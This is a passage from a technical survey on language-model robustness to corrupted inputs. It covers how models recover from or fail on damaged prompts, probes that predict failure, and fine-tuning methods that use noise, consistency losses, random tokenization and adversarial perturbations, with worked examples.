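The conversion fails when the sender transmits token numbers. At a bit error rate of 0.0026, only about 4.4% of 17-bit tokens arrive wrong, but each wrong one is an unrelated word or fragment, which typos do not imitate. Word dropout is a closer match, although it only removes information, whereas a wrong word can also add false information. Word dropout could overstate or understate the damage from packet loss. Its gaps are unmarked, which makes the test harder than real packet loss, but they are also scattered, which makes it easier than losing several neighbouring words at once.

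## What happens inside a model when it recovers or fails

A damaged prompt often still contains enough information to determine the answer. If noise turns the 6 in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 into a 0, the other numbers still show that 12 comes next. A model that has learned how such sequences continue may answer correctly even if it was never trained on damaged ones. Garg and Beck call this "spontaneous context restoration", and they looked inside networks to see how successes differ from failures.

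### Models that never saw damage

Text from the web is full of typos, so a pretrained language model has already been trained on damaged inputs. To avoid this, Garg and Beck trained two small transformers from scratch on clean number sequences, with each number as one token. Some sequences rose or fell by a fixed step, some alternated between adding and subtracting, and some rose by a step that grew by one each time. The larger model had ten layers and 4 million parameters. Both models had only attention, without the feedforward network that normally follows it in each layer.

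At test time, the researchers replaced some of the numbers with zeros or random values, but never the last one before the answer. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, the ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67% when 30% were replaced and to 23% when half were. Learning to continue clean sequences was therefore enough to produce some tolerance, at least for sequences in which dozens of numbers follow one rule.

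They also tested five pretrained models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They damaged the question or passage but protected the answer choices and the answer phrase, and they counted a correct answer as a repair. This definition is generous because a model could answer correctly by luck or without reconstructing the question. For example, one question asked which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. Function words replaced half of its words, including "skin" and "heat", but a model could still use "warm" and "rubbing" to pick the option "dry palms".

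### Where the damage acts

Activation patching shows which positions carry the influence of the damage at each layer. The experimenter runs the model on the clean input and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the damaged input and overwrites the vectors at chosen positions in one layer with the saved ones. The experimenter measures how much this changes the correct token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The evidence is causal because the experimenter changes the vectors directly.

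In the first layer of the ten-layer model, overwriting a damaged position changed the logit about 20 times as much as overwriting an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, overwriting an intact position had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all the effect was at the output position, where the prediction is read. The pretrained models followed the same pattern on all three tasks, although the layer at which intact positions overtook damaged ones varied. For these models, Garg and Beck could use patching only on inputs with replaced or misspelt words, because it needs clean and damaged inputs with the same number of tokens.

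Part of this pattern follows from the design of a transformer. Before the first layer, intact positions hold the same vectors in both runs, so overwriting them changes nothing. After the last layer, only the output position affects the answer. The influence of the damage must therefore move from the damaged positions to the output position, whether the answer is right or wrong. The experiment also shows that the influence spreads to other intact positions first, before the middle of the network, but it doesn't identify a place where the model repairs the input.

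Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and this running total is called the residual stream. At intact positions, each layer's attention contributed a similar amount while the total from earlier layers kept growing, which suggests a gradual process. Garg and Beck then disabled attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights, by making them average all earlier tokens equally. When they disabled all eight heads in one layer, accuracy at 30% corruption averaged 65% across layers, compared with 67% in the intact model. If one layer had been indispensable, the average would have dropped to about 60%. This is also causal evidence, but several layers could still perform the same function and compensate when one of them is disabled.

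### Rebuilding broken words

The feedforward networks in pretrained models also seem to matter when damage breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split ordinary words into pieces and followed the vector at the last piece through Llama2-7B. At each layer, they found the entry in the model's vocabulary closest to that vector. Around layer 15 of 32, the closest entry was the original whole word more than 80% of the time. When they added a typo instead, the figure was about 40%.

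Kaplan and colleagues next removed the few feedforward contributions that pointed to the whole word. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", the recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random contributions barely changed it. When a country's name was split in two, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time. This fell to 41% after the targeted removal and 74% after a random one. The feedforward networks therefore help recover split words. For typos, the evidence shows only that the original word often reappears. This mechanism should help less with bit flips in token numbers, which leave no pieces of the word to rebuild it from.

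There is little sign that language models have a part used only to correct typos. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition. They picked out the 0.5% of feedforward neurons whose activity rose most when the definition contained a typo. As a control, they used correctly spelt text split into the same number of tokens as the text with typos. Switching these neurons off in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with a typo and from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so the neurons matter at least as much for ordinary reading. Tsuji and colleagues say their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb.

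### How far the damaged state drifts

Another approach is to compare the vectors at the output position for the damaged and clean inputs. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the ten-layer model, the similarity stayed near 0.95 when the model answered correctly but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed.

Garg and Beck measured how well cosine similarity separates the two groups using ROC-AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The ROC-AUC was 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the layer and the kind of damage. They calculated it separately at each corruption rate, so the result does not merely reflect how much damage there was. It is still only a correlation, and in the last layers it is unsurprising, because the output vector determines the prediction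 and a nearly unchanged vector must give nearly the same answer.

In pretrained models, cosine similarity worked less well. It still separated failures from successes on passage questions with missing or replaced words. With misspellings or irrelevant sentences, and on the multiple-choice tasks more generally, successes and failures often stayed about equally close to the clean state. A linear probe, which classifies a vector by a weighted sum of its numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples, did better. The vectors therefore contain information about success that the overall angle does not capture. Garg and Beck suggest that feedforward networks and knowledge from pretraining are responsible, but they did not test this.

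Detecting damage is easier than predicting its consequences. On the science questions, a probe on the first layer of the pretrained models distinguished damaged from clean prompts with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. Plausible errors were easier to detect in later layers. When the wrong number lay within the sequence's normal range, the AUC in the ten-layer model was only 0.60 after the first layer and rose to 0.84 by the seventh. The model presumably has to compare a number of ordinary size with others in the sequence before the error becomes detectable.

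### The linearization test

Garg and Beck also asked how the correct token's logit changes as the output position's vector moves from its clean state to its damaged state. Let h be the clean vector at some layer, e the damaged vector minus the clean one, and g(h) the logit that the remaining layers produce from h. They moved the vector a fraction α of the way, from a quarter to the whole distance, and compared the true change in the logit with a straight-line forecast:

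true change = g(h + αe) − g(h)

predicted change = α ∇g(h)·e

r(α) = |true change − predicted change| ≈ ½α²|eᵀHe|

Here ∇g(h) is the gradient, or slope, of g at the clean state, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The approximation on the right holds for small steps. If g were linear along e, r would be zero.

For example, suppose the logit at distance t from the clean state is 10 − 2t − t². The slope at t = 0 is −2, so the forecast is that the logit falls by 2 for each unit of distance. The table compares an input whose damage moves the vector by 1 with one whose damage moves it by 2.

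| Total displacement | α | Predicted change | True change | r(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | −8 | 4 |

In the real models, the forecast was close for both successes and failures at α = 0.25. At α = 1, Garg and Beck found that its error was about four times larger for failures than for successes in one comparison and six to eight times larger in others. The two groups looked almost the same in the first layer and differed more in deeper layers.

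They interpret this as greater curvature, meaning that failed inputs push the vector into regions where the output bends sharply. A simpler explanation is that failed inputs push it further. In the example, both inputs follow the same curve, yet the one with twice the displacement has four times the error. The distances probably did differ a great deal, because squared distance between vectors of equal length is proportional to one minus their cosine. A failure with a cosine of 0.40 therefore has 12 times the squared distance of a success with a cosine of 0.95.

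Garg and Beck reply that distance alone would keep the ratio between the groups constant, whereas it grew from about two at α = 0.25 to about four at α = 1. The ratio in the example is indeed constant, at four, but it would also be constant if the two inputs differed in curvature instead. A growing ratio requires terms beyond the second derivative, and with those terms a longer displacement can also make the ratio grow. Failure is therefore correlated with non-linearity, but the cause of the correlation is still unknown. Their fine-tuning experiment supports their explanation somewhat better, since error per unit of displacement fell as tolerance rose.

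### Predicting failure before the model answers

Cosine similarity and the linearization test both require the clean input, which a receiver doesn't have. Garg and Beck therefore trained a linear probe that uses only the damaged prompt. It takes the vector at the prompt's last position after the first layer and estimates the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything. The probe's mean ROC-AUC was 0.78, and the averages for the five models ranged from 0.75 to 0.80. Early layers after the first added little.

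When the probe flagged the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk, it caught 16 to 33% of all failures, on average 2.6 times as many as random flagging. Between 58 and 77% of the flagged prompts failed. If 250 out of 1,000 prompts would fail, flagging 100 at random would catch about 25 of them, and the probe, at its average performance, would catch 65. It would also flag 35 prompts that would not fail and miss 185 failures. The probe is useful for deciding which prompts should get a limited number of repeat requests or extra checks, but it can't show that the remaining prompts are safe.

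The probe's score of 0.78 also pools different corruption rates. More corruption causes more failures, so part of the score may come from detecting how corrupted the input is, an effect that the separate calculations for cosine similarity excluded. The probe may also detect hard questions, because a wrong answer counts as a failure even if the model would have missed the clean question too.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares its probe with a simple baseline. The probe used the prompt's last vector to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so much of the probe's signal came from something else. Comparing the failure probe with a baseline that uses only the corruption rate would similarly show how much the probe adds. Garg and Beck recommend their probe where conditions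 at least partly match those of its training, and they did not test it on bit errors or lost packets.

### What instruction tuning adds

None of this explains why a chatbot replies in clean prose to a garbled prompt. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a mild disturbance that changes how text is cut into tokens but leaves every letter intact. They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, cutting the text either at random or into single characters. All three models had been instruction-tuned, which means that after pretraining they were trained on examples of requests and good replies.

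| Model | Share of normal score kept, random cuts | Share kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

An unusual tokenization can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right instead raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

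Models that had only been pretrained could not write coherently after a prompt split into single characters. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". At most 32% of the words in these replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning, and later training stages added less.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the pretrained models had failed to understand the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words cut in unusual ways, and the pretrained version succeeded 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version at 92.0%. But neither version could reliably tell an unusual cut from a spelling mistake. When shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelt word with unusual cuts and asked which was misspelt, they scored 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

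Their explanation is that a pretrained model continues a text in the style it finds, including any apparent mistakes, while instruction tuning teaches it to treat the prompt as someone else's turn and answer fluently however the prompt looks. To test this, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. With the usual markers between request and reply, 79% of the words in its answers were on the list, compared with 7% without any markers. When they kept the markers but used the two halves of an ordinary answer instead of a request and reply, the share was 18%. The model needed both the markers and real request-reply pairs to reach the high share.

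A model that was never trained on damaged text therefore seems to tolerate it for at least two reasons. Pretraining teaches it to work out words and patterns from incomplete evidence, and instruction tuning stops it from copying the damage into its reply. Because instruction tuning has this effect, a fluent answer to a noisy input is weak evidence that the model recovered what the sender wrote.

Neither source works equally well in every language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages, cutting the text into tokens at random. Three instruction-tuned models lost on average 24%, 11% and 10% of their normal scores. The loss was comparatively small in English and larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Much of the loss remained when the new cuts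 produced about as many tokens as the normal ones, so longer inputs were not the main cause.

Later training can also leave a model fragile. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles, such as counting letters, using only text split into tokens the normal way. It scored 94% on puzzles split that way and 29.8 points lower on puzzles split at random. These puzzles depend on spelling more than most tasks do, so the drop may be unusually large. Still, a model fine-tuned on clean text for a narrow task may not keep the tolerance that general instruction tuning provides.

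## Fine-tuning text models on corrupted inputs

Fine-tuning on deliberately damaged inputs (noise-augmented fine-tuning) can increase a model's existing tolerance. The experiments below used typos, missing or replaced words, zeroed numbers and unusual token boundaries. None trained a model on flipped bits or lost packets, so their results apply to channel noise only by analogy.

### The basic algorithm

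The trainer starts with ordinary fine-tuning data, which consists of clean inputs x and correct answers y, and adds a corruption step to the usual procedure:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of clean pairs (x, y)
    for each pair:
        with probability c, set x' = x
        otherwise, set x' = corrupt(x, r)
    loss = -log P(y | x'), averaged over the batch
    change the trainable weights to reduce the loss
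```

Here c is the share of examples that stay clean and r is the corruption rate. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the answer:

−log P(y | x′) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the answer is the single token "12" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 after the damaged prompt, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Damaging a text takes almost no computing time, so a training step takes about as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

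The trainer still has to choose the kind of damage, the rate r, the clean share c, which weights to train and which tokens to count in the loss. A bad choice for some of these can ruin the model.

### Damaged inputs and wrong answers

Fine-tuning data often also contains accidental errors, and their effect depends on whether they are in the inputs or the answers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two in three models. The researchers damaged 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples, either by putting typos in about 10% of the input's words or by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows results for Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters.

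| Training data | Accuracy on positive or negative reviews | Score on passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 68.0 |
| Typos in 20% of inputs | 94.2% | 70.0 |
| Typos in 40% of inputs | 94.2% | 69.6 |
| 20% wrong answers | 90.7% | 60.9 |
| 40% wrong answers | 57.7% | 49.7 |

Some of the other results are irregular. Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 on passage questions when 30% of the training answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were, so single figures deserve little weight. Overall, though, wrong answers clearly did far more harm than typos. The scores measure ordinary performance and do not show whether training on typos made the models more tolerant of noise.

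A typo in the input leaves the training target correct, whereas a wrong answer in the training data pushes the weights in the wrong direction. If there are two possible answers and 40% of the training labels are flipped, a model minimises its average loss by giving the right answer a probability of only 0.6. This is just above the 0.5 needed to favour the right answer, so a model that also memorises some of the flipped examples can easily favour the wrong one.

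Careless corruption of an input can make its training answer wrong. If "4 apples" becomes "6 apples", the original answer no longer matches the text the model reads. Garg and Beck therefore left parts of each input uncorrupted.

### How much damage to train on

Garg and Beck also measured the effect of the corruption rate. They fine-tuned all the weights of the ten-layer model that continues number sequences, using a fifth of its original training sequences. In each run, they replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the numbers with zeros and trained the model to predict the next number of the clean sequence. The learning rate was an eighth of its original value.

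Training with 50% of the numbers damaged gave the best result. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell to one half when about 40% of the numbers were damaged. Afterwards, it fell that far only at 90%, the heaviest damage tested. Accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. Training at 70% and 90% lowered clean accuracy to 0.922 and 0.600, respectively, and improved tolerance less than training at 50% did.

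A likely reason is that very heavy damage leaves too little to learn from. At a corruption rate of 90%, only about 15 of the 150 numbers in a training sequence stayed intact. The first ten positions contained on average one intact number, which is not enough to work out the rule, so much of the training amounted to guessing.

The 50% result depends on an unusually favourable task. The sequences follow strict rules and are highly redundant. A zero also rarely belongs in them, so it marks the damaged position much as an erasure does. Natural language is less regular and less redundant, and its damaged positions are harder to identify.

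When Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on corrupted text, no single corruption rate was best for all tasks and types of corruption. Fine-tuning brought the clearest gains on questions about a passage, and with misspelt, replaced or missing words. Gains were smaller on science and common-sense questions. Irrelevant sentences left little room for improvement because the model already performed well despite them.

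Trainers can draw the noise rate at random instead of fixing it. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, left half of their training documents clean. For each of the others, they drew a rate between 0 and 1 and corrupted that share of the words by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. On average, this corrupted about a quarter of all words. The method suits a receiver whose link quality varies, because the model trains on both light and heavy damage in the same run.

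It is less clear how many clean examples a trainer needs. Garg and Beck's run at 50% apparently included no undamaged sequences, yet the model kept its accuracy on clean inputs. But that model had only one narrow task. A general language model could lose abilities that the fine-tuning data does not exercise, so mixing in clean text is an easy precaution.

### Forgetting

Further training can destroy abilities a model already has, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Tao and colleagues saw this when they trained the last four layers of existing language models on pairs of clean and character-damaged text. With a learning rate of 0.00001, their measure of noise tolerance improved, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to nearly zero. With a tenth of that rate, the models kept their accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on damaged text from SST-2, a collection of film reviews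 that a model must classify as positive or negative.

The collapse also shows why stable predictions are a poor goal in themselves, because a model that gave the same output for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues trained the upper layers of nine models on character noise. With 10% of characters wrong, the average divergence between clean and noisy predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.17, which does not necessarily mean the answers improved. The training also increased the spread between the models' curves from 4.9% to about 12%, so an average curve would predict a tuned model's behaviour less well.

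Training only the last four layers may have been part of the problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama2-7B rebuilds split words around the middle of the network, so changes to the last layers come too late to affect that step.

Tao and colleagues had more success adding character noise to instruction tuning, pairing each damaged request with a correct reply. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and used LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they also trained each model the same way on clean inputs. The task in AG-News is to choose a news item's topic from four options.

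| Model and task | Inputs in training | 0% of characters wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG-News | Clean | 67% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
| 1.5B, AG-News | Noisy | 68% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | Clean | 90% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | Noisy | 87% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| 7B, AG-News | Clean | 76% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| 7B, AG-News | Noisy | 72% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
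| 7B, SST-2 | Clean | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| 7B, SST-2 | Noisy | 91% | 88% | 77% | 74% |

The largest gain was 19 points, for the 7B model on SST-2 with 30% of characters corrupted. At that rate, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, and the model trained on clean inputs scored close to chance.

Tao and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of clean accuracy as essentially unchanged. After noisy training, the 7B model lost four points on clean AG-News text and remained less accurate than the ordinary model at noise rates up to 20%. The 1.5B model lost three points on clean SST-2 text and was also worse until the text was severely corrupted. In both cases, the ordinary model would have been the better choice for text with only a few typos.

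They conclude that trainers should add noise during instruction tuning rather than afterwards. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned when they trained it on noise. The correct replies may matter more, since a model that ignores its input cannot produce them.

### Which words count in the loss

The basic algorithm computes the loss only on the answer. Pretraining has no separate answer, because the model learns to predict every next token of a text. Pretraining on text with random typos therefore teaches the model to write typos and penalises it for failing to predict unpredictable letters.

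Kojima and colleagues solved this in two steps. They left the damaged words out of the loss, so the model reads them but never has to produce them. For each remaining word, they replaced the usual target, the single correct next token, with the full set of probabilities that the original model computes from the clean text. Their loss is

L = −(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵥ P₀(v | clean text before j) log P(v | noisy text before j),

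where j runs over the N tokens that belong to undamaged words and v runs over the vocabulary. P₀ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and P is the model in training. Because it penalises different outputs for the clean and damaged versions of a text, this is a consistency loss.

Suppose a document contains "the cat sat" and noise turns it into "the cta sat". The loss skips "cta". At "sat", the original model, given "the cat", might assign "sat" a probability of 0.6 and all other words together 0.4. If the model in training, given "the cta", assigns "sat" only 0.3, the loss for this simplified two-way choice is 0.87. It falls to its minimum of 0.67 when the two models' probabilities agree. The model in training cannot reach this agreement across different texts by ignoring its input, because the fixed original model's predictions vary with the text.

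Kojima and colleagues used LoRA to train five models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 64 million tokens of web text each. Switching off the matrices that LoRA adds restores the original model, so the computer does not have to hold a second copy in memory.

They then damaged half the words in two classification tasks, using the same four kinds of edit as in training. The training raised accuracy on the damaged text by 1.9 to 5.8 points. For Llama3-8B, noise lowered accuracy on film reviews from 94.6% to 90.9%, and the training raised it to 93.0%. On news topics, noise lowered it from 83.3% to 78.5%, and the training raised it to 82.1%. Summaries of damaged documents also improved for four of the models but got worse for the other, GPT2-XL, which was the smallest and oldest.

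Fine-tuning had very little effect on performance on clean text. On six English multiple-choice tests, no model's accuracy rose or fell by more than 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance because each test had at most 1,000 questions. On tests in four languages, accuracy rose or fell by up to about two points.

Kojima and colleagues compared their loss with simpler ones under the same settings. The table gives Llama3-8B's accuracy on news topics.

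| Further training | Half the words damaged | Clean text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| Predict every token of clean text | 73.9% | 68.9% |
| Predict every token of noisy text | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Noisy text, skipping damaged words | 41.1% | 63.3% |
| Skipping damaged words and matching the original model | 82.1% | 83.8% |

The model scored 0.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, so it had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Skipping the damaged words prevented part of this drop, and matching the original model prevented the rest.

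The comparison probably overstates the full method's advantage. Even ordinary training on clean text lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, which Kojima and colleagues attribute to the small batch size. With better settings, the simpler losses would presumably have done less damage. Still, a method that works under poor settings has a practical advantage. The results also strongly suggest that training a language model to reproduce noisy text unchanged is a mistake.

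### Contrasting one prompt with another

A model can also be trained by comparing inputs with each other, without a fixed original model as a reference. Contrastive training teaches it to represent clean and damaged versions of an input similarly and different inputs differently. Tao and colleagues used this method on a sentence-embedding model, replacing half of the matching pairs in its training data with pairs made of a clean sentence and its misspelt copy. With 10% of characters wrong, the model kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% after the same training without noise, but it performed slightly worse on clean text.

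Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, applied the idea to the answers of language models. Their method, CoIPO, takes a clean prompt, its damaged version and a clean prompt from a different task. It appends the correct answer to the first prompt to all three and computes the model's probabilities at each answer token. With p standing for these probabilities, the loss is

L = KL(p_noisy ‖ p_clean) − KL(p_noisy ‖ p_other),

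summed over the answer tokens. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far q is from p, and it is zero when they agree.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt, 0.6 after the damaged one and 0.5 after the unrelated one. The loss is then 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29. If training raises 0.6 to 0.88 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 0.002 − 0.326 = −0.324. A model that ignored its prompt would give the same probabilities in all three cases and have a loss of zero, so the second term discourages that shortcut. However, all three sets of probabilities in the published formula come from the model being trained, so nothing in the formula stops the clean prediction from moving towards the noisy one.

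Yang and colleagues trained on 25 collections of language tasks and tested on five, where the task was to judge whether sentences agree, follow from each other or express a positive opinion. They damaged the inputs with misspellings, replacement words, random strings and irrelevant phrases. All four kinds of damage also appeared in training. In the test's examples, the damage is in the instruction. The table shows average accuracy, weighting the four kinds equally.

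| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean instructions | Damaged instructions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 55.1% | 44.5% | 81% |
| Alpaca-7B | Plain, on noisy prompts | 57.3% | 54.1% | 94% |
| Alpaca-7B | CoIPO | 67.0% | 63.1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75.3% | 71.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain, on noisy prompts | 77.9% | 76.6% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoIPO | 83.9% | 83.3% | 99% |

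CoIPO was clearly the most accurate on damaged instructions, but it led by a similar margin on clean ones. Plain fine-tuning on noisy prompts was about as tolerant, meaning that the model kept about the same share of its clean accuracy. Most of CoIPO's advantage therefore seems to come from doing the tasks better in general.

Plain fine-tuning may also have been a weak baseline. It lowered Alpaca-7B's accuracy on one paraphrase test from 62.0% to 41.0% with clean instructions, which suggests that something went wrong in training. It caused no such loss in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and there the gap between the two methods was only one point (84.0% against 85.0%, averaged over clean and damaged instructions).

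CoIPO did not cause general forgetting. The three Qwen models improved by 4 to 9 points on the GSM8K maths problems, although the training data contained no mathematics, possibly because they learned to give answers in the expected format. In programming, the 7B Qwen model lost about 3 points, while the larger two gained about 7 and 3. The older Llama-7B lost about a point in mathematics and stayed level in programming.

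### Random tokenization

Random tokenization splits text into different tokens without changing any letters, so it prepares a model only for unusual token boundaries. Steger and colleagues used a procedure called StochasTok, which picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that together spell the same thing. For a text of m tokens, it does this αm times, so α = 0.5 increases the number of tokens by 50%.

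They applied this when fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama on spelling puzzles, where training with normal tokens had left the model fragile. With α = 0.1, accuracy fell only slightly on heavily split text. With higher α, it stayed almost constant even when the test text had three extra splits per original token. The model lost no accuracy on normally split puzzles, and the change does not slow its answers because it affects only training.

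In a small model trained from scratch, using random cuts in pretraining gave only mild tolerance, while adding them in fine-tuning gave much more. Steger and colleagues also put ten solved examples with random cuts into the prompt, without changing any weights. The 8-billion-parameter Llama then solved 80.7% of heavily split puzzles, compared with 72.3% when the examples were split normally. On six general tests, the gains were at most about four points.

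StochasTok favours some ways of splitting a word into tokens and cannot produce others. Suppose a vocabulary contains all single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". StochasTok leaves "revolution" whole because no two entries combine to spell it, even though "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" do. Steger and colleagues therefore also sampled uniformly from the possible splits. This made little difference when the test splits were random, but it helped when they searched for the split most likely to produce a wrong answer. Channel noise is not chosen to cause errors, so StochasTok may be enough for it.

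Kojima and colleagues got much worse results with random cuts. When they pretrained Llama3-8B further on text with randomly dropped merges, its accuracy on clean news topics fell to 1.1%. They attribute this to the model having to predict many different ways of cutting each word. A trainer can avoid this by cutting only the input at random and tokenizing the answer normally. Even then, random tokenization cannot teach a model to deal with a wrong letter or a missing word.

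### Training on the worst small change

Random noise may rarely produce the changes that hurt a model most. Adversarial training looks for those changes and trains on them. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but the method does not require an attacker. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combined it with LoRA and two other methods that train only a small part of a model. Their goal is

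min over θ of the average of max L(e + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here θ stands for the trainable weights, e for the input's embeddings, δ for a small change to them, and L for the loss on the answer y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a change of size ε can cause, and training adjusts θ to minimize it.

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so they approximate it using the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss along each entry of the embedding. For small changes, the loss rises by about g·δ. The largest rise comes from moving every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so δ = ε sign(g). If g = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, then δ = (0.1, −0.1) and the loss rises by about 0.4. Random signs would raise and lower the loss equally often. The difference is greater in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given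 gradient. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the size of ε. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort bank customers' questions into 77 topics, using 1,000 examples. Ordinary LoRA reached 66.4%. Adversarial training reached 72.9% with ε = 0.0001, but only 63.0% with ε = 0.001 and 4.4% with ε = 0.01.

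These figures are for clean test questions, which seem to account for much of the method's benefit. With DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, and a small training set, adversarial training raised LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 points on clean questions and by 17 to 19 points on questions with replaced, deleted or swapped words. The method therefore mainly helped the model learn from few examples. With all the training data, its gain for BERT on clean questions shrank to 0.2 points.

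Full fine-tuning gained only 0.9 points on average in the same small-data test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights focuses the method and limits overfitting. But their comparison lists only gains, so full fine-tuning may have started from a higher score.

Adversarial training on embeddings also fails to protect against deleted characters. In a word-relation task, deleting a character lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 60.7% with ordinary LoRA, and accuracy under the same deletion was 60.8% with adversarial training. A word with a missing character produces different tokens, whose embeddings can fall well outside the small region around the original that the training covers. Training on small displacements therefore makes more sense for embeddings sent as analogue values than for text with wrong letters.

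Cohen and colleagues' method for training on misspellings generates every possible single-character edit of one type, such as every deletion, and uses the gradient to pick the edit expected to raise the loss most. This increased accuracy to 65.1% on text with deleted characters and from 56.8% to 62.8% on text with swapped characters, while accuracy on clean text changed by at most 0.2 points. They did not compare the method with training on random edits of the same type, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the gradient and how much from training on misspelt words.

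For models that generate text, they had GPT-5.2 write damaged variants of each training example, five in the published prompt, and trained on the variant with the highest loss. With 200 examples, Llama-2-7B's score on questions about tweets rose from 51.6 to 65.6 when characters were deleted and from 56.1 to 64.2 when words were deleted. Its score on clean questions also rose, from 68.1 to 80.8. As a share of the clean score, its score rose from 76% to 81% with deleted characters but fell from 82% to 79% with deleted words.

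### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise-augmented fine-tuning | Inputs with correct answers | Almost none |
| Matching the original model (Kojima and colleagues) | Ordinary text without answers | A second forward pass, through the original model |
| CoIPO (Yang and colleagues) | Answers, and prompts from other tasks | Forward passes for three prompts per example |
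| Random tokenization (Steger and colleagues) | Access to the tokenizer | Longer inputs |
| Adversarial change to embeddings (Cohen and colleagues) | Answers, and a well-chosen ε | A second forward and backward pass |
| Variants written by another model (Cohen and colleagues) | Answers, and an outside language model | A forward pass for each variant |

All of these methods require access to the model's weights, but none needs a corrector or a longer prompt after training. The best choice depends mainly on the available data. A trainer with questions and answers for one task can start with the plain algorithm, using a random corruption rate and some clean examples. For a general model without such a task, matching the original model on ordinary text is the approach with the best evidence of preserving other abilities.

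The case for the more elaborate methods is weaker than their reported gains suggest. CoIPO and adversarial training improved clean accuracy about as much as noisy accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning with better settings or more data might achieve some of the same improvement. A fair test would give plain noise-augmented fine-tuning the same computing time and equally well-chosen settings, then compare each model's accuracy on corrupted inputs and the share of clean accuracy it keeps.

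## Training with a simulated channel inside the network

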